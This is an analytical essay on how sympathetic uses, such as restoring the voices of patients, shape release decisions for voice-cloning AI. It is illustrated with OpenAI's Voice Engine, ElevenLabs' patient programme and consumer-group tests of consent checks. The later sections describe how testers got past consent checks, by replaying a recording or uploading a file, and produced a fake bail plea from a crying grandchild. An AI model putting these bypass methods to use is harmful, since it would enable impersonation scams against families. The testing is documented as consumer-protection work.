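# How sympathetic beneficial uses shape release decisions for dangerous AI capabilities

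## What a sympathetic use is and how release decisions are made

Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to generate speech that sounds like them. A model that OpenAI previewed in 2024 needs only a 15-second sample. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) reports that doctors used the model to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. A fraudster can use the same ability over the telephone. In a March 2023 consumer alert, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described a call in which a panicked grandson says he has wrecked the car, landed in jail and needs money. The caller is really a scammer using a cloning program and a short clip of the grandson's voice, perhaps from something posted online. Both uses require a recording and some words to speak, so the inputs don't distinguish the patient from the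 fraudster.

A dual-use capability is an ability of an AI system that people can use for both helpful and harmful ends. Scientists used the term "dual-use" before it was applied to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, applies it to research that can help in healthcare or energy but that people could also misuse, for example to develop biological weapons.

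Companies and lawmakers deciding what to do with a risky capability often hear about the people it would help most. A sympathetic use is a use of such a capability by people in need who most others feel deserve help, such as disabled, ill or bereaved people. The served group is the people whose need someone cites in favour of a release. A carve-out is a rule or design that makes an exception for a named use or group when a developer or law otherwise withholds a capability. Examples would be a hospital programme for a voice model that nobody else may use, or a clause that exempts medical devices from a ban.

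"Sympathetic" describes how other people respond to a need, not how large the benefit is. Harms also have sympathetic victims, such as a grandparent frightened by a scam call, and sympathy for them doesn't show how large the harm is. SecureWorld, a cybersecurity news site, reported from FBI figures that distress scams, in which callers imitate a relative in trouble, cost victims more than $5 million in 2025. AI-enabled fraud of all kinds cost more than $893 million that year. The true sums are probably much higher, but distress scams made up less than 1 percent of the recorded losses.

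### From internal use to downloadable weights

A release decision is the choice of who may use a capability, in what form and under what conditions. There are several options between open and closed, though people often argue as if those were the only two. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, based on systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022. As release becomes more open, outsiders can study and audit a system more easily and power is less concentrated in a few large companies, but the developer has less control over the system. The release options that matter most for sympathetic uses are internal use, partner preview, vetted access, a public interface and downloadable weights.

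In internal use, only the developer's staff run the model. The developer keeps every form of control, and outsiders learn only what it chooses to show them, which may be a flattering selection.

In a partner preview, the developer gives a few chosen organisations access under contract. OpenAI's voice partners had to obtain the original speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, while OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored its use. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a developer that serves a small set of customers from its own servers can update or shut down every running copy with minimal disruption. The drawback for the people the use is meant to help is that they cannot apply individually, so a patient gets access only if her hospital is a partner.

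The developer does not always choose alone. In June 2026 OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model, because of worries about its skill at hacking. It opened the model to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI sent the names of customers to the US government, which gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. An executive order signed that month had told federal agencies to design a voluntary process in which they would help select trusted partners. The order expressly created no mandatory licensing, as the law firm Taft noted in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. OpenAI went along with the government's request but said that such a process should not become the long-term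 default. Critics cited by Roytburg and Nolan objected to an informal system with no published criteria and no appeal. The same objection applies to carve-outs, since a group left off the list has little basis for challenging the decision if no stated rule excluded it.

Under vetted access, people apply to use a capability instead of being hand-picked, and a gatekeeper checks whether each person or organisation qualifies. AI companies tend to call this trusted access when vetted users get a capability, or lighter restrictions, that the public does not. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot for people who defend computer systems, alongside baseline safeguards for all users. By April, users who passed higher levels of verification could use more powerful tools, up to a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens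 powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic was meanwhile giving only about 40 organisations access to its own hacking-capable model, Mythos Preview.

Control at this step is only as good as the gatekeeper's check. Solaiman warns that approved users can lend out a password or share a screen. A stricter check also places a greater burden on honest applicants, and ill or disabled people might have to give their medical records to a software company.

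A developer that opens a public interface has reached general release, meaning that anyone who signs up, pays or downloads can have the capability. The interface may be an app or an API, a channel through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. The developer no longer selects its users, but the model still runs on servers that it controls. It can log requests, limit their number, filter the answers, block an account, and patch or withdraw the model for everybody at once. Researchers call this arrangement structured access, a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces to the researcher Toby Shevlane. The paper sums up the developer's powers under it as enforcing policies, monitoring and revoking. However, the *International AI Safety Report* found that attackers still succeeded at a high rate, even though developers had made safeguards harder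 to get around.

Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine how it turns an input into an output. Once a developer posts them for download, anyone with suitable hardware can run, change and share the model, and can remove its safeguards far more easily than through an interface. The developer cannot make users install a fix or delete their copies. Hosting sites can delete their own copy, which stops many casual wrongdoers, but a determined one will find the file elsewhere. Because developers have little control after release, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that those who plan to publish weights analyse the risks before training, while they can still revise the design.

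The groups a model serves have their own good reasons to want a downloadable version. Users can keep sensitive data on a personal device, and volunteers can adapt the model to a language the developer neglected. A company can also change a hosted model without notice, while a downloaded copy stays the same, which is important to someone who speaks through a synthetic voice every day.

A developer can later release a model it has withheld, or close an interface it has opened, but it cannot take back published weights. Plans to release a model gradually also sometimes fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days later.

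One model can also be at several of these steps at once. While OpenAI limited voice cloning to itself and later to its partners, it was already using the same model for ChatGPT's spoken replies, with voices made only from real speakers it had selected, as OpenAI later explained. The public could hear fluent synthetic speech but could not use the model to copy a relative's voice. Assessing a claim that a company "released" or "withheld" a model therefore requires checking which functions it made available and to whom.

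### Access as distinct from release

The step a developer chooses determines who may use the system, but those people may still be unable to do anything useful with it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Release* that debates about release neglect this problem. They use "release" for whether a component of a system is available and to whom, and "access" for what people need in practice to use it. They divide access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, skill, eligibility by age or country) and utility (whether the system handles the user's language, for instance, or works with speech and images as well as text).

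Their comparison of four language models illustrates the difference. Anyone could download the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it took at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before servers and electricity. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights private and paid to host it, and a person with no technical training could use it through a chat window. Llama was harder for most individuals to use, even though it was more open on the usual scale. The prices date from early 2025, and much smaller models could already run on a phone, but a label such as "open" still doesn't show whether a given user can afford and operate a model.

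A release meant to help a group can therefore fail to reach it, because the app may cost too much or work badly in the language its members speak. Ease of use also helps wrongdoers. Solaiman and colleagues point to apps that put a simple interface on an image generator and so let people with little skill make sexual pictures of others without their consent. They write that as a system reaches more people, it reaches more of those who benefit and more malicious actors.

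They do not measure the two effects, and there is little reason to expect them to grow at the same rate. A fraudster can put up with a clumsy tool and needs a clone that holds up only for a short phone call, while a patient needs one that works all day on a device she can operate. A general release of a voice model therefore probably helps the fraudster sooner, unless someone also adapts the model for the patient. Checks against misuse are weak. Solaiman and colleagues note that many voice-cloning platforms forbid users to clone a person without consent, but most ask for no proof of it.

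### What a sympathetic use does in a debate

Most simply, a sympathetic use can count as a benefit of release. It is good for patients to speak in their own voice again, and anyone deciding on a release should weigh this benefit by how many patients the product helps and how much it helps them.

A sympathetic use can also justify an exception that gives one group the capability although others should not have it. The size of the group matters less here, because a programme for two hundred patients may be worth having even if they would make little difference to an assessment of a product with millions of users. But the argument supports only the exception, so showing that hospitals should have a voice-cloning tool does not settle whether everyone else should.

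A sympathetic use can also make it harder to criticise the whole product. *What is the Point of Fairness?* (Bennett and Keyes, 2019) discusses computer vision for blind people, including software that recognises the faces of conversation partners. Bennett and Keyes fear that surveillance technology will be justified by its usefulness to blind people while its documented misuse is ignored, and they warn that people who question it "may be shamed". They argue from case studies and don't measure how often this happens, but it is easy to see how it could. A critic who objects to face recognition in general has to explain why the blind user in the advertisement should go without it, even if the critic would gladly let that user have it.

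One story can have all of these effects at once. A company may cite a patient's use of its voice model as a benefit while her doctors ask for a hospital exception, and a journalist who doubts the model as a whole may hesitate to write about it. None of this implies bad faith. The FTC, which had no product to sell, presented the same two cases when it announced a contest for ideas against harmful voice cloning. It wrote that the technology could let people who had lost their voices "speak as themselves again", and in the next sentence it named extortion scams against families.

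People who sincerely want to help can still misjudge what is needed. Critics use the term "disability dongle" for inventive technology that fails to address a real accessibility need, and they often apply it to the products of companies that use accessibility for superficial gains. *AccessLens* (2024), which describes a tool that detects barriers in everyday objects, raises this criticism about its own work, which suggests that good intentions alone do not answer it.

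### Questions for every case

Six questions make it possible to compare cases as different as a cloned voice and a model of biology.

- Who appears as the beneficiary? It may be a named patient, a type of person, or a future patient whom a treatment might one day cure.
- How many people have the need? A single moving example gives no indication, and the number who have a condition is usually larger than the number whom this product would help.
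- What did the company release? The answer has to name the function and the step, since a demonstration with one patient and a public cloning service may rest on the same model.
- Did a narrower alternative exist? This means a product or access rule that meets the same need while giving fewer people the risky capability. The marginal benefit of a release is its benefit beyond what the best narrower alternative would give. It is a counterpart to marginal risk, the *International AI Safety Report*'s term for the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.
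- Who bears the risk? The grandparent who picks up the phone is seldom the patient who gained a voice, and never agreed to the exchange.
- Did the served group get access? A company can cite patients in March and open the product to advertisers in June, and the patients may still be waiting for a version that works with their equipment.

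## OpenAI's Voice Engine and patients who have lost their speech

Voice Engine is the voice model that OpenAI previewed in 2024. OpenAI built it in late 2022 and within a year was using it in products with fixed voices, but has been much slower to let customers copy a voice of their choosing. The patient in the preview needed voice copying, which OpenAI now sells to businesses under rules she would probably have trouble meeting.

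### How the model copies a voice

Voice Engine is a text-to-speech model, which turns written words into audio. OpenAI explained in June 2024 that it had trained the model on recordings paired with transcripts. The model learned to predict the most probable sounds for a given text, allowing for differences in voice, accent and speaking style, so it could produce the same sentence as many different kinds of speaker would say it.

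To copy a person's voice, a user supplies a 15-second sample, its transcript and the new text. The model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, a method called diffusion, until the result is close to how that person would have said the new text. OpenAI does not retrain or adjust the model for each speaker.

Earlier tools for making a personal synthetic voice needed much longer recordings. People who expected to lose their speech could record themselves in advance, a practice called voice banking, but those who lost it suddenly often had no suitable recording. An old video or voicemail may contain the 15 seconds of usable speech that Voice Engine needs, so a voice can also be copied without the speaker's participation or knowledge.

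### From fixed voices to five partners

OpenAI first tested Voice Engine internally on a mix of public and private voice samples. From the summer of 2023 it demonstrated the model to senior policymakers and discussed the risks with them. In September it used the model for ChatGPT's voice mode, and in November it opened a speech API that let developers have text read aloud in six preset voices. Professional actors had recorded a 15-second sample for each voice.

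OpenAI began private trials of Voice Engine with outside partners in late 2023. According to The Japan Times, it told reporters in March 2024 that it would offer the tool to as many as 100 developers through an application process. When it announced the tool later that month, about 10 developers had access. A spokesperson said OpenAI had scaled back the release after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creatives. Dropping the application process probably mattered as much as the lower number, because a small clinic unknown to OpenAI could no longer apply.

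In the preview it published on 29 March, OpenAI described what five of the partners were doing. The last column of the table assesses each use and does not come from OpenAI.

| Partner | Use of Voice Engine | Does it require copying one particular person? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age of Learning, an education company | Reading scripted material to children and answering pupils, in more varied voices than the presets | No |
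| HeyGen, which makes video avatars for businesses | Translating videos into other languages while keeping the speaker's voice and accent | Yes |
| Dimagi, which builds tools for community health workers | Giving workers spoken feedback in their own languages, including Swahili and Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya | No |
| Livox, a communication app for disabled people | Giving people who don't speak a distinctive voice that stays the same across languages | Usually not |
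| Lifespan, a hospital group in Rhode Island | Recreating the voices of patients whose speech a tumour or neurological condition has impaired | Yes |

For three of the five partners, a larger library of voices from consenting actors, in more languages, would have met most of the need. This narrower alternative would not have let partners clone the voice of anyone they had a recording of. Cloning was essential for the hospital's patients and for HeyGen's customers, whose work included product marketing and sales demonstrations.

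OpenAI wrote that imitating people's voices carried "serious risks", especially in an election year. Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone's voice* (2024) noted that New Hampshire authorities were investigating robocalls in which an AI-generated voice imitated President Joe Biden just before the state's primary. OpenAI urged banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity. It also called for policies to protect people's voices, public education about deceptive AI content, and better ways to trace where audio and video come from.

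The partners' contracts required them to obtain consent and tell listeners that the voices were AI-generated. They also barred partners from building tools that let individual users create their own voices. Before any broad release, OpenAI wanted to add a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice to the service, and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

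### The patient in the preview

O'Brien (2024) profiled the patient, a preschool teaching assistant named Alexis Bogan, for the Associated Press in *Meet the 21-year-old woman who lost her voice to disease*. In August 2023 surgeons spent ten hours removing a tumour that was pressing on her brain stem, and the operation damaged her tongue muscles and vocal cords. After months of therapy, people could understand her in a quiet room. Elsewhere friends and family struggled to follow her, and when the telephone rang at home she passed it to her mother.

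OpenAI approached the hospital first. In early 2024 it was looking for promising medical uses of the model, and it had noticed two resident doctors at Lifespan, Fatima Mirza and Rohaid Ali, who had used ChatGPT to simplify surgical consent forms. The doctors then looked for a pilot patient, and Bogan's surgeon, Konstantina Svokos, thought of her.

Bogan had to go back several years to find a usable recording, a school project in which she explained how to make a pasta salad. The doctors used only 15 seconds of it, because kitchen noise spoiled other parts and because future patients might have nothing longer than a voicemail to a relative. The cloned voice occasionally mispronounced a word or missed an intonation, but the flaws were mostly hard to notice.

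In April 2024 the doctors gave Bogan an app that only she can use. She types a sentence and her phone reads it out in her teenage voice. She was soon using it about 40 times a day, to order coffee, to ask where things were in shops and to talk with her father, who has hearing loss. She told O'Brien that it had brought back some of her confidence. She also wondered what she would do as she grew older and the voice stayed a teenager's. Her daily use is better evidence of benefit than a demonstration clip, but the figure comes from her first weeks with the app, when novelty may have raised it.

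When OpenAI wrote in its March preview that doctors had restored Bogan's voice, she did not yet have the app and so was not using it in daily life. OpenAI accurately described her condition as a loss of fluent speech, but others were less precise. Brown University (2024) wrote on its neurosurgery department's website that the model had "corrected" her speech difficulty, when in fact her own speech was still impaired and she used the app to speak. The notice referred readers to OpenAI's page and to coverage in *The New York Times*.

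### What became of the hospital pilot

By May 2024 Bogan's doctors had begun cloning the voices of other willing patients in Rhode Island and hoped to take the technology to hospitals around the world. Later accounts still centre on Bogan. Mirza and Ali discussed her case in a July podcast interview, NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *Love and Large Language Models* (2024). In December *NEJM AI* published a short perspective on it by Mirza and colleagues, Mirza (2024), in *AI Grand Rounds*. Two months later The Brown Daily Herald's *How Rhode Island physicians are changing patient care using AI* (2025) quoted Ali as saying that the work had started "a kind of global conversation".

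There appears to be no published count of the patients who received a voice, and no trial or case series. Bogan's case shows that the method can work on a short, imperfect recording. A single case can't show how often the method fails, whether people keep using the voice after a year, or how much better they do with it than with an ordinary synthetic voice on the same phone. Someone who orders coffee through an app benefits partly from the typing and the loudspeaker, which would also work with any other clear voice. The clone adds a sense of being oneself, which Bogan plainly valued but nobody seems to have measured.

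The size of the group is equally uncertain. Ali told O'Brien that millions of people with strokes, throat cancer or neurodegenerative disease could benefit, and Mirza and colleagues write that voice impairments affect millions of Americans. Those are counts of people with a condition, and the app helps only those who can type, have a recording from before their illness and want to sound as they did then. A stroke, for example, can damage a person's ability to find words as well as to pronounce them, and an app that reads typed text aloud does little for someone who struggles to find words.

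Mirza and colleagues accept that voice cloning is dual-use, but they argue that suppressing it "may inflict tangible harm on patients". They are right that withholding a capability has a downside, and that worries about deepfakes can lead people to overlook it. But Bogan received her voice while OpenAI was withholding the model from the public. Her case is a good argument for giving hospitals access, but it also shows that a patient can be helped without a general release.

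### Custom Voices

OpenAI eventually sold the ability to copy a voice from a recording, as a feature called Custom Voices that runs on newer speech models. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access for organisations that want to speak to customers "in their unique brand voice", for example through customer support agents and brand avatars. OpenAI limited the feature to eligible customers for safety reasons, and told interested companies to contact its sales team. It was still directing customers to the sales team to ask about eligibility nine months later, when it launched a model that can listen and speak at the same time (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026).

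OpenAI's current documentation sets out the procedure for a customer that has been accepted:

1. The speaker, whom the documentation calls the voice actor, reads a fixed sentence aloud. In it the speaker declares that they own the voice and agree to OpenAI using it to create a synthetic voice model. The sentence exists in 16 languages, and any departure from the script makes the upload fail.
2. The customer uploads a separate sample for the model to copy. It can last up to 60 seconds, twice the limit given in OpenAI's *Text to speech*, an older version of the instructions.
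3. The voice in the sample has to match the voice in the consent recording. The service rejects a mismatched speaker.

An organisation can create at most 20 voices from recordings, and each speaker must record a specific sentence. This requirement implements the first safeguard OpenAI called for in 2024, proof that the speaker is knowingly taking part. It is a sensible defence against the obvious abuse of uploading a stranger's voice from the internet, because the stranger has probably never recorded that sentence.

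### A spoken check for people who cannot speak

To prove consent, the speaker must record a set sentence, which a patient who has lost all speech cannot do. A relative cannot read it for her, because the relative's voice would not match the sample, and an old family video won't contain it. Under the published rules, then, she cannot have her voice copied, even if she can clearly consent by typing, nodding or signing a form. This is an inference from the procedure. OpenAI does not say that people without speech are ineligible, and it may not have intended to exclude them.

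Bogan's position is slightly different because she can speak intelligibly in a quiet room. She might get through the sentence if the software recognised every word. The match would be harder, since it would compare her voice after surgery with a clip from before it. Injury to the tongue and vocal cords changes many of the features that software uses to tell speakers apart, so it would probably reject her, though nobody has reported trying. She could pass by submitting a sample of her present speech, but according to the documentation the model copies exactly what it receives, so she would get a clone of her impaired voice.

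The procedure works better for someone in the early stages of a degenerative disease, who can record both the sentence and the sample while still speaking clearly. That person still needs an eligible organisation to apply on their behalf. A speech clinic would reach the limit after 20 patients, although the same limit is generous for a company with one brand voice and a few support agents.

Jeff Harris, who led the product at OpenAI, anticipated this problem. He told O'Brien in May 2024 that a voice authentication tool might be "limiting for a patient like Lexi", using Bogan's nickname. He expected that OpenAI would need close relationships with medical providers in particular, and would give them "a little bit more unfettered access". Hospitals would then control which patients benefited from the exception. The current documentation describes no such arrangement, but it refers customers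 to a supplemental agreement with further terms, and the sales team may be able to grant exceptions, so a hospital could have one privately. A patient or small clinic could not tell from the public rules that they could ask for one.

OpenAI also offers a feature called prompt-to-voice, which requires no recording. Any API customer can describe a voice in words, such as its pitch, accent and roughness, and receive a new synthetic voice that fits. An organisation can create up to 100 of these. The feature would suit some of the people Livox serves, who may never have had a voice of their own and want one that isn't robotic, but it wouldn't give Bogan her voice back. OpenAI forbids descriptions that ask for a named person. It also doesn't allow children's voices, so a child couldn't use the feature to sound like a child. The voices work only in GPT-Live, OpenAI's conversational system, and not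 in the plain text-to-speech service that an app like Bogan's would more naturally use.

Patients can also get voice clones from other companies. *Banking on My Voice*, a first-person account of life with motor neurone disease, describes how its author received a free clone from the voice company ElevenLabs in 2025, made from a short recording that predated the illness. Such alternatives limit the harm done by OpenAI's check, but they also reduce the added benefit to patients that can be claimed for OpenAI's own product.

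### When the company retires a voice

People who rely on a hosted voice need the company to keep it running. OpenAI will shut down tts-1 and tts-1-hd, the models behind its 2023 speech service, on 6 January 2027, and it gave customers about three months' notice. *OpenAI silences familiar voices* (Snell, 2026) describes the effect on Listen Later, an app that reads saved articles aloud. Many of its users are visually impaired, and some have listened to the same voice for years.

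Snell, who used one of these voices for an audio newsletter, chose an old model because it was one of the few modern ones that did not occasionally omit, rewrite or invent text. The replacement that OpenAI recommends for tts-1 is a conversational model, and the documentation shows developers how to instruct it to read the text without adding commentary. An added sentence is an annoyance in a newsletter, but it would make a person who speaks through the model appear to say something she never said, in her own voice. Whether Bogan's app relies on any of the retiring models is unclear, but her case shows that retiring a model could have serious consequences for a patient.

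### Careful testing or favourable publicity

OpenAI presented the preview as a way to learn from small trials before deciding whether to release the model widely. Its conduct towards the general public fits that description well, and it moved more slowly than a company that wanted only to win the market would have. It withheld voice copying from the public for more than a year after building the model, although startups were already selling the same thing. It cut its planned release by about 90% when outsiders objected or advised caution. In June 2024 it said that its next model with built-in speech, GPT-4o, would also launch with preset voices only. More than two years after the preview, copying a voice from a recording still required approval and proof of consent.

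OpenAI also did not hide its commercial interest. It listed HeyGen's marketing videos second among the uses and Bogan's case last. Journalists did much to make her the public face of the technology, and her doctors were glad to help. They believed in their work, which had improved her life.

Other facts favour a less flattering reading. OpenAI filed a trademark application for the name Voice Engine ten days before the preview. Companies routinely file for names, so this shows only that it had a product in mind. It is stronger evidence that OpenAI had the capability first, then looked for patients it could help, and within months presented one of them publicly. It might have done the same for a genuine trial, which also needs patients, but a trial produces findings. OpenAI promised "preliminary insights and results", but the preview consisted mostly of descriptions and audio clips. OpenAI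 reported no error rates or failed cases, and did not say how many people had used each application or how well the watermark had held up.

The later product is a better test, because lessons from a trial should show up in the design of what follows. Its consent sentence, matching sample and review of customers all address risks of abuse that OpenAI had named in 2024. The main lesson about patients was just as clear. Harris had said that a voice check could shut out someone like Bogan and had suggested a remedy, but the public rules don't reflect this.

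OpenAI may have a respectable reason for not exempting people who cannot read the sentence aloud. Fraudsters would ask for the exemption too, and running it safely would take staff who can check with hospitals, all for a group that would bring in little money. OpenAI may also have judged that other companies were serving these patients well enough. If so, patients were no longer a reason for the product by the time it went on sale, and the preview is poor evidence of whom Custom Voices helps. These explanations would be much easier to believe if OpenAI published a medical route with stated criteria and some account of how the Rhode Island patients fared.

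## Voice cloning already on sale and services for people losing their speech

The term "voice cloning" probably came from work with patients. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) credits it to researchers, including King, who were making synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease around 2012. The disease, whose most common form is amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), gradually takes away control of the muscles, including those that produce speech.

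In April 2018 the ALS Association, an American charity, launched Project Revoice to let people with ALS bank their voices while they could still speak. For the launch, the project also cloned the voice of Pat Quinn, co-founder of the Ice Bucket Challenge, which raised hundreds of millions of dollars for ALS research. Quinn had lost his speech without banking his voice, so the project used footage from the many interviews he had given about the challenge. Mukherjee (2018), in *This Tech Gave the ALS Ice Bucket Challenge’s Co-Founder His Own Voice*, quotes him as saying that he had disliked his old computer voice and often avoided conversations because of it.

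A charity was already offering both voice banking and cloning from old recordings in 2018. But few patients had as much footage as Quinn, and software that needed only a short clip could help many more. ElevenLabs, which launched its first model in January 2023, sold such software to the general public. Customers could clone a voice from 30 seconds of audio, and more than a million people registered, according to *Investing in ElevenLabs*, a page by a16z, one of the company's investors. ElevenLabs started its programme for patients in 2024.

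### ElevenLabs' Impact Program

The programme began as a small American project for people with ALS and now accepts anyone with permanent voice loss. ElevenLabs has promised free voices to one million people and values this at $1 billion "in-kind", since it gives licences rather than money. That is $1,000 per recipient, according to MediaPost's *What Michael Caine And John Wayne Have In Common*. The figure is a poor guide to cost or benefit, because a software licence usually costs far less to supply than to buy and many recipients would never have bought one.

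In March 2026 ElevenLabs (2026) reported that it had supported about 7,000 people, or 0.7 percent of the target. The same press release claimed "millions of users and thousands of businesses" as customers. Even if "millions" means only two million, patients make up fewer than four in every thousand users. "Supported" could also mean anything from being issued a licence to using the voice daily.

The partner numbers are also easy to misread. The press release mentions more than 800 nonprofit and communications partners, while ElevenLabs' website now gives a figure of more than 2,500 organisations across healthcare, education and culture. Its directory includes Tobii Dynavox, which makes communication equipment for disabled people, but also a martial arts club in Mauritius that wants voiceovers for its event teasers and a historic district with a covered bridge that is updating its audio tour.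 The club and the district may be good causes, but a stock voice would serve them well. Both also appear on the company's healthcare page, *Restoring voices, restoring identity*, below the figure of 2,500, so a visitor could easily take that for the number of organisations helping patients.

ElevenLabs' *Expanding access* explains that patients apply by opening a free account and choosing the partner charity for their region and diagnosis. In Spain the partner is adELA, the national ALS association, which signed an agreement with the company in October 2026. According to Europa Press' *ElevenLabs y adELA se unen para que el paciente de ELA* (2026), the patient sends adELA a document proving a voice disorder, and adELA tells ElevenLabs whether the case qualifies. The patient's medical papers therefore go to people who know the disease instead of to a software company. Patients don't have to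 be adELA members, and they can use current or old recordings. Speech therapists will install the system during their visits.

An approved patient receives a five-year renewable licence, although it is described in the press release as "for life". It will last for life if ElevenLabs always renews it, and people who speak through the service have to trust that the company will.

ElevenLabs also verifies voices manually, which helps people who can no longer read a consent sentence aloud, as OpenAI's published rules require. ALS News Today's *An AI voice can improve quality of life for people with ALS* describes a woman who proved her own identity and could then verify the voice of her husband, who had not spoken for a year and a half. A dishonest carer could abuse this process, but would have to identify themselves to do so.

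Patients need more than a licence. Bridging Voice, a partner charity that has worked with more than 8,000 people with ALS, writes in *Giving Tuesday* (2026) that a clone works only when someone sets it up correctly, teaches the user and family, and is there when something goes wrong. The charity was asking for donations to fund this help, but the point is plausible. At the Spanish launch, a patient named Antonio, who has lost his voice completely, called his communication "quite acceptable" but added that he could no longer keep up with a conversation and had to choose his moments. A clone doesn't solve that problem because it doesn't help him produce words faster.

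### Which patients need a clone from old recordings

The MND Association, a British charity for people with motor neurone disease, compares four services in a chart that it last revised in October 2025. The table draws on the charity's *Voice banking services*.

| Service | Audio needed | Cost | Offline use | Are old recordings enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ElevenLabs | 30 seconds for an instant clone, 10 minutes for a professional one | Free | Saved phrases only | Yes |
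| Acapela | 50 phrases, about 8 to 10 minutes | Free with the charity's funding, otherwise about £90 a year or £895 outright | Yes | No such option listed |
| Apple Personal Voice | 150 phrases | Free | Not listed | No such option listed |
| SpeakUnique | 125 sentences, or 2 minutes of existing audio | Free with the charity's funding, otherwise £175 to £300 | Not listed | Yes |

The Apple row is out of date for anyone with current software. Since iOS 26, Personal Voice has needed only 10 recorded phrases and builds the voice on the device in under a minute, 9to5Mac reports. Reading the 150 phrases it used to require is exhausting for someone with weak speech muscles, so ElevenLabs' short sample was a large advantage. Most of that advantage has gone for English speakers who have an iPhone and can still talk. According to the chart, British applicants to ElevenLabs need a code from the charity,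 but the company's website now takes applications without one.

People who can still speak clearly can bank their voices, so they don't need a tool that copies anyone from a stray clip. This includes many people recently diagnosed with ALS and people awaiting surgery for mouth cancer. One ElevenLabs programme is in effect voice banking with a newer model. It gives British patients with oral, head and neck cancers a free plan so that they can clone their voice "before speech loss", according to the company's *On track to help 1 million people regain their voice*.

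Voice banking also has a safety advantage, because a stranger who has found a video of someone online can't easily get that person to read out 50 set phrases.

People who lost their speech before they could bank it do need old recordings. Some had a stroke or an operation, and others fell ill before banking was common. Sarah Ezekiel, a British woman with motor neurone disease, could find only a muffled eight-second clip from a 1990s home video, with a television in the background. The specialist working on her voice had asked for an hour of audio and told AFP, in a report carried by Space Daily, that his "heart sank". He rebuilt her voice with ElevenLabs' technology. Neither Acapela nor Apple could have done this by the methods in the chart, and SpeakUnique's two-minute minimum would have ruled her out too.

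Most people now have hours of recordings of themselves on a phone, so cases as extreme as Ezekiel's should become rarer, but they won't disappear. Even at 21, Alexis Bogan, the patient in OpenAI's preview, struggled to find a usable recording.

Some patients who could bank their voices dislike the result. Jules Rodriguez, an American with ALS, tried older voice banking and found that it sounded unnatural. In June 2024 he switched to an ElevenLabs clone made from earlier recordings and felt like himself again, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює голоси людей, які більше не можуть говорити* (2026), which summarises a Science News report. His experience is evidence against the older software more than against voice banking itself, since a provider can use a modern model with the same recording session. There seems to be no published comparison of the four current services on the same patients.

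ElevenLabs also supports far more languages, with 32 listed in the chart compared with two for Apple and only English for SpeakUnique. It is the only one of the four services available to a Hindi or Ukrainian speaker. A big reason for this range is probably that the company's commercial customers want to dub and narrate for audiences everywhere.

People who have never had clear speech, such as some with cerebral palsy, do not need a clone because a designed voice or one from a consenting donor would serve them.

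### Consent checks on the open market

In January 2024, robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire to skip the state's primary. Two and a half years later, testers for the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, used a service called Speechify Studio to clone Biden's voice from a speech and produce the same message. The group's *Draft Complaint* (2026) describes the test. Law students prepared the complaint for the group to send to state attorneys general and the FTC.

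Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, examined six companies' voice cloning tools in March 2025 by trying to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concluded that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked users to tick a box, or make a similar declaration, that they had a legal right to the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Claburn reported that three of those four, and Descript, opened an account for anyone who gave a name and an email address.

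The other two companies had somewhat stronger safeguards. Resemble AI required users to record audio in real time, but the researchers got past this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript required a specific spoken consent statement, which NBC Miami described as difficult to fake without a clone from another service. Other services were easy to access, so someone who got past a competitor's checks could use the cloned voice to get past Descript's.

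One company responded that it already screened customers, used a voice captcha and blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it’s me, voice cloning services demand stronger voice deepfake detection*. A block list would help against another Biden robocall, but it wouldn't stop someone from cloning the voice of a private person, such as a grandson whose voice is on TikTok.

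ElevenLabs sells voice cloning and also gives free licences to people losing their speech. A patient who wants a free licence must prove a medical condition to a charity, while in the 2025 test a paying customer could copy somebody else's voice by ticking a box. The charity's check reserves the free licences for people who qualify. It isn't designed to prevent impersonation, so it isn't evidence of how safe the main product is.

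Speechify also has a sympathetic history, since Cliff Weitzman founded it to help with his own dyslexia and to help others with similar disabilities. People with dyslexia benefit from hearing text read aloud, and any pleasant stock voice can do that. Speechify added cloning for creators and businesses, on plans advertised from $19 a month. By July 2026 it was asking users to read a script, but the Consumer Federation of America's testers found that it did not check whether they had read the right words, and that they could skip the step by uploading a file. They also got it to speak as a crying grandchild who needs $5,000 for bail. The federation is an advocacy group and its report gives only one side, but others can easily repeat the tests.

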